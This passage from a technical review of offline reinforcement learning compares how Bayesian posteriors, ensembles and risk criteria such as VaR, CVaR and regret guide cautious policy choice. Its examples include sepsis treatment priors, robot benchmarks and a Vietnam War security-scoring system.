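A posterior over transition models avoids zero weights because it learns from separate transitions instead of whole episodes. For a deterministic candidate, the policy's transition table in each sampled model needs only one row per state, the row for the action the policy takes there. Every logged use of that action in that state counts, whatever happened earlier or later in the episode. In the example with 50 steps, the posterior uses about 45,000 relevant transitions, while importance sampling has only five matching episodes. The posterior also gives a spread of values from which EvC can calculate a VaR or CVaR, whereas a single run of FQE gives only one number.

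The drawback is that this approach relies on the recorded state, as FQE does, and also on the prior wherever the log has no data. Suppose the operator from the one-step example considers a third action that nobody has tried, and a success is worth 1, as it is for the action "fast". Because the log has no data on the third action, its posterior is the same as its prior.

| Prior on the failure rate | Mean value | VaR at 0.05 |
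|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), uniform | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Beta(1,9), about 10% failures | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Under the uniform prior, the percentile criterion rejects the untried action by a wide margin. Under the second prior, it ranks the untried action above "slow", which has a VaR of 0.66 after 200 tries. Importance sampling would at least make the gap in the data obvious, because no record matches the untried action, but the posterior produces a plausible-looking figure under either prior.

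An operator can check for this problem by counting how often the log contains the action the candidate would take in each state, weighting each state by how often the candidate would reach it in the sampled models. If the log has few or no examples of a large share of the candidate's decisions, the VaR mostly reflects the prior, and recalculating it with a more pessimistic prior shows how much it depends on that choice. The sepsis paper recommends the stricter rule of considering only actions with enough data and policies close to what doctors already do, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

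## When does a cautious choice turn out badly?

Lowering the tail level makes a guarantee stricter, but it doesn't help if the posterior leaves out the environments where the policy fails. Suppose a policy's value has a normal posterior whose standard deviation is half what it should be. The operator reports the VaR at 0.05, which is 1.64 of these standard deviations below the mean. That is only 0.82 correct standard deviations below the mean, so the true value is lower than the reported VaR about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

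### A tail that is too thin

The prior alone can make a cautious choice turn out badly. The Beta(1,9) prior that ranked an untried action above slow would also raise fast's VaR from 0.549 to 0.794. If the prior's 10% failure rate came from experience with a better machine, the guarantee would be wrong, and no one could tell from the log.

Ensembles of neural networks can be overconfident for other reasons. Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, tested whether an ensemble's confidence is lower when its prediction is wrong. They trained 100 networks on logs from four mazes and three simulated robots. They used the ensemble to predict which of two policies would earn more reward over the next 10 to 50 steps, from a wide range of starting states, and left out pairs with nearly equal values. The ensemble's answer was the one most networks gave, and a larger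 majority counted as higher confidence. The table shows the share of wrong answers for the robots, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Robot | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 19% | 43% |
| Hopper | 5% | 33% |
| Walker | 3% | 26% |

In most cases, more than half of the questions received the same top confidence score, so an operator who wanted to act only on the safest tenth of the answers could not have identified them.

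Koul and colleagues then tried using 100 networks in the ensemble instead of 10, adding random prior functions, and using networks that predict each part of the next state in turn. Most variants brought no "sizeable and consistent improvements". The result for random priors is disappointing because Osband and colleagues had found that these priors improved joint predictions, although on much smaller problems.

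One variant based confidence on a statistical interval for the difference between the two policies' values. It scored better than voting for HalfCheetah, but probably because it produced few distinct confidence levels. The score was the area under a curve that plots the error rate among the most confident answers against the share of questions answered, so lower is better. The interval method scored 0.191 and voting scored 0.219. The curve starts at zero error by definition and runs in a straight line to the first measured point, so a method that reported the same confidence for every question would score half its overall error rate, or 0.187. Voting clearly beat constant confidence only for Walker, with 0.068 against 0.080.

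These tests compare pairs of policies and do not measure a 5% tail directly. They still matter for VaR and CVaR, because if all 100 networks give the same wrong answer, a tail measure computed from them cannot reveal the error. Koul and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kostrikov and Nachum, which found that bootstrap intervals for a policy's value tend to be overconfident when data are scarce or coverage is poor.

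Reweighting an ensemble can leave even fewer models to estimate its tail from. PSPO, the method in Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, trains ten networks and gives more weight to those whose predictions agree with the current value estimates. The weights were so uneven on the HalfCheetah logs that the ten networks counted as only 1.3 to 2.0 models, compared with 3.3 to 7.5 on the Hopper logs. PSPO uses the weights to train a policy, not to measure risk. An operator who calculated a VaR from the HalfCheetah weights would get little more than the value in one or two models. Agreement with the value estimates also doesn't prove that those models fit the real transitions.

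An operator can partly check for this problem by holding back some logged episodes and using the posterior to predict the behaviour policy's returns in them. If the held-out average returns for groups of similar starting states fall outside the 90% intervals much more than a tenth of the time, the posterior is too narrow. This check covers only actions that are well represented in the log. For other actions, the operator still depends on the prior or on how the networks extrapolate.

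### Regret and randomised hedging

Even a perfect posterior can lead to a poor choice if the criterion doesn't match the goal. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024) consider an operator who wants to limit regret, the difference between the value of the best action in the true model and the value of the chosen policy. For a tail level δ, the operator seeks the policy with the lowest (1 − δ) quantile of regret under the posterior.

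The usual cautious rule chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the posterior mean minus β standard deviations. With a normal posterior and a suitable β, this bound is the VaR. A two-action version of an example by Petrik and colleagues shows how this rule can fail. One action is worth exactly 0, and the other's value is normally distributed with mean 1.645 and standard deviation 1. Both have a VaR of 0 at the 0.05 level, so the percentile criterion ranks them equally.

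The uncertain action is at least as good as the certain one in 95% of models, so its regret at the 95% level is 0. The certain action's regret at the same level is 3.29, because choosing it means giving up everything the uncertain action would have earned. Penalising uncertainty reduces the risk of a loss but also rules out actions that might have been very good.

The fast and slow policies show the same conflict, and also why choosing between them at random can help. The posterior for slow's value is so narrow that we can treat the value as fixed at its mean of 0.676. In the third row, an operator uses fast in a random 72% of episodes.

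| Policy | VaR of the value at 0.05 | Regret at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Always fast | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Fast in 72% of episodes, slow in the rest | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The percentile criterion chooses slow, which has the highest regret of the three. Mixing reduces regret because it limits both possible mistakes. If fast is very good, the operator misses only 28% of the gain, at most 0.09. If fast is bad, the operator suffers 72% of the loss, also at most 0.09 in all but the worst 5% of models. No other mixture has a lower regret at this level. The benefit is larger when two actions look equally good. For two independent actions with standard normal values, an equal mixture lowers regret at the 95% level from 2.33 to 1.39. The operator has to randomize anew in each episode, because a single random choice for the whole hospital would expose all its patients to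 the same mistake.

For larger problems, Petrik and colleagues minimise an upper bound on regret. Let mₐ be the mean amount by which action a beats the policy, and let sₐ be the standard deviation of that amount. With k actions and a normal posterior,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\max_a\Big\{m_a+s_a\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}\Big\}$$

Their algorithm, BRMOB, finds the action probabilities that minimise this bound or a similar one based on the number of unknown parameters. In synthetic one-step problems with 5 to 100 actions, it generally had the lowest regret, but it did worse when there were many more actions than parameters. Choosing the action with the highest mean also beat choosing the one with the highest lower confidence bound, and the researchers found no value of β that reversed this.

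Petrik and colleagues acknowledge that lower confidence bounds are appropriate for maximising the VaR of the reward, but they object to using them to minimise regret. Regret counts a missed gain as heavily as an actual loss of the same size. That may suit a recommendation service, but a hospital that would have to answer for extra deaths has good reason to treat the two differently.

### Policies that learn after deployment

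A cautious policy may also perform worse than necessary because it never tries anything the log doesn't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions and 100 tries. In the log, the first action succeeds half the time, and the second never appears. A policy with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always takes the first action. A policy that remembers earlier results can try the second action and keep using it if it works.

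Suppose the second action's success rate has a uniform prior, and the agent's rule is to try it ten times and continue with it only if at least six tries succeed. On average over the prior, this rule earns about 60 successes in 100 tries, compared with 50 for the known action. If the second action never works, the rule still earns 45. Its VaR at 0.05 is about 45.5, below the known action's 50, so the percentile criterion rejects it. The operator therefore gives up about ten successes on average to avoid losing about five in the worst case.

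Ni and colleagues developed this idea into NEUBAY, which maximises the mean return over an ensemble of 100 networks. Each simulated run uses a single network throughout, which respects the fact that the true environment stays the same. The policy has a memory, so it can learn during an episode which network fits best. NEUBAY also simulates much longer runs than most methods, often 64 to 512 steps. After H simulated steps, the estimate of the total return is

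$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H\hat Q$$

where r̂ⱼ is the predicted reward at step j and Q̂ is the estimated value of what follows. Without a penalty for unfamiliar actions, Q̂ tends to be too high. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. A run ends early if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.

The table compares average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The rival is the best of all the methods compared on the first two benchmarks, and the best method that learns a model on the other two.

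| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, running robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets but had a lower average on every benchmark. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Hospital logs most resemble this last group because they record competent but narrow practice.

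Ni and colleagues also tested a more cautious version of NEUBAY by adding a penalty for disagreement and leaving everything else unchanged. On the first benchmark, a small penalty barely changed the average score, which was 80.4 with it and 80.1 without, but the largest penalty lowered the average to 57.4. The effect varied widely between logs. On one Hopper log from a half-trained policy, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

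### Caution in other Bayesian methods

A method can adapt to new evidence and still be cautious. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also start with an ensemble of networks and update each network's weight by Bayes' rule after every step. If two networks start with equal weights and assign the observed transition probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. On 10 of 12 D4RL logs, predictions in simulated runs were more accurate overall with updated weights than with equal weights. The method then searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, updating the weights along each branch.

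The search still subtracts a penalty wherever the networks disagree about the value, and removing the penalty lowered average performance. The full method averaged 80.25 on the 12 logs, against 76.50 for MOBILE, a leading conservative method. This lead is uncertain because the 76.50 comes from Chen and colleagues' own run of MOBILE, while Ni and colleagues list an average of 80.0 for it on the same 12 tasks. Most of the gap between the two MOBILE averages came from one Hopper log, on which MOBILE scored 8 in Chen and colleagues' comparison and 32 in Ni and colleagues'.

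PSPO, which Lin and colleagues describe as free of pessimism, averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the best competing method. It does not penalise uncertainty, but it does penalise departures from the behaviour policy. Removing that penalty lowered scores by 5% to 79%, depending on the dataset. The returns PSPO predicted during training were consistently higher than those it achieved, so an operator could not use them as a guarantee.

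*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a method with an adjustable degree of caution. At each step, the method keeps the k models with the lowest predicted values q and weights them in proportion to exp(−q/λ). If two models predict values of 2 and 4, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at λ = 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 at λ = 10. Increasing k also makes the method less cautious. Like other methods that apply caution at every step, it doesn't directly control the VaR of the whole return.

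### Average scores and the tail

These benchmark averages don't measure what the percentile criterion is meant to protect, which is performance across all the environments that could have produced the log. A D4RL score is an average return in only the true environment. Even within a single environment, ranking by averages can be misleading. In the currency task, for example, RAMBO had a higher mean than 1R2R but a much worse tail.

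An operator deploys the result of only one training run, so differences between runs give some indication of risk. On one Walker log, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 over six runs with a standard deviation of 23.0, while MOBILE averaged 87.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the scores were normally distributed, the worst 5% of runs would average about 59 for NEUBAY and 85 for MOBILE. Six runs are too few to confirm these estimates, but NEUBAY's higher average clearly came with a higher risk of a bad result.

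The settings for NEUBAY and its competitors were also tuned by testing policies in the true environment. This removes much of the danger that caution is meant to address, because a setting that produces a disastrous policy is discarded before the final results are reported. Ni and colleagues suggest tuning on the posterior instead, as SOReL does, and bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

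This reply is limited because average scores can't show whether bold methods have bad tails or conservative methods have good ones. The benchmarks do show that strong penalties can greatly reduce average performance, and an operator should want evidence of a better tail before accepting that reduction.

### Sepsis treatment and the choice of prior

Researchers can rarely check from real records whether a cautious choice was right. Valdettaro and Faisal developed a method for maximising the posterior mean value and tested it on synthetic problems and the sepsis data. The method starts from a slightly randomised policy, draws new models from the posterior at each step, and adjusts the action probabilities to raise the average value in those models. Valdettaro and Faisal consider exploration undesirable in high-risk settings, so they use policies without memory, which cannot follow the adaptive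 rule from the two-action example.

In the synthetic problems, the researchers knew the true environment. They generated 250 environments for each log size, and their method did best when data were scarce. Delage and Mannor's second-order approximation was slightly but consistently worse.

For sepsis, the researchers could only compare policies under the posterior. With their pessimistic prior, the new policy had a clearly higher posterior mean value than the optimal policy for the best-fitting model. But the new method maximises posterior mean value, so this result shows only that the optimisation worked, not that more patients would survive.

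A small calculation shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose the log shows that a treatment was used five times in some state and led to three different next states and no deaths. The first prior gives each of the 752 states a parameter of 0.072. The second, pessimistic prior allows only death and the three observed states, and for illustration gives each a parameter of 1.

| Prior | Mean probability of death at the next step | 95th percentile |
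|---|---|---|
| All 752 states possible | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Only death and observed states | 11% | 31% |

A cautious operator would look at the last column, where the two priors differ by a factor of more than 40. The second prior discourages rare treatments, as intended. However, it would also discourage an effective treatment that doctors had seldom used, and five records are too few to tell whether a rare treatment is effective. Valdettaro and Faisal leave how to choose a reliable prior to future work.

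### A security score from the Vietnam War

In the sepsis data, doctors sometimes made different choices for similar patients. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025) study a log with no such variation in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*. During the Vietnam War, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System combined 169 indicators into a security score from 1 to 5 for each region. Air Force commanders used the scores when choosing targets, giving the highest priority to regions with low scores. Dell and Querubin (2018) compared regions just above and below the cut-offs and found that the air strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement.

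Jia and colleagues asked whether analysts at the time could have improved the system. They used scores from the last quarter of 1969 and outcomes from January 1970. Because the scoring was deterministic, they had to predict the effects of untested scores with flexible Bayesian models, whose predictions depend on the prior.

Their measure of caution also differs from the percentile criterion. A new rule can raise the average outcome in nearly every plausible model and still harm the same minority of regions each time. The VaR of the average outcome would not reveal this. Jia and colleagues therefore define the average conditional risk (ACRisk), which compares the new rule with the old one separately for each group of similar regions. Its posterior average is

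$$\sum_x p(x)\,\Pr\big(\text{group } x \text{ does worse under the new rule}\mid\text{log}\big)$$

where p(x) is the share of regions in group x. The chosen rule has the highest posterior mean outcome among those that keep this risk below a set limit.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Changing the score has a 2% chance of harming the first group and a 30% chance of harming the second. If the average risk must not exceed 10%, the operator can change the score for the first group, for an average risk of 1%, but not for both, which would raise it to 16%. Each combination of group and score has a fixed probability of harm, which the analyst can compute from posterior samples, so the limit is a linear constraint. This makes the search much easier than for the percentile criterion. However, the measure ignores the size of the harm, so a group that becomes slightly worse off counts as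 much as one that is severely harmed.

The original system used decision tables to combine the indicators in several stages. Jia and colleagues kept this structure to keep the new rule easy to understand, and changed either the last table or all of them. In both cases, the learned rules rated most regions as more secure. They gave more weight to economic and social factors and less to military ones, even when the goal was a better military outcome. Nobody can test these rules, and the outcomes cover only one quarter, but the direction of the change agrees with the separate evidence that the air strikes did harm.

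This case also shows a danger of measuring caution against current practice. Limiting the risk of harm to almost zero would have ruled out nearly every change, because some risk always remains when the log contains no alternatives. The most cautious choice would have been to keep the original scores, which encouraged air strikes.

A looser limit can even improve the average outcome. In some of Jia and colleagues' simulations with noisy data, the constrained rule had a higher average value than one learned without the constraint. The constraint prevented changes that looked good only because of noise, much as caution prevents the winner's curse in the example with a thousand actions.
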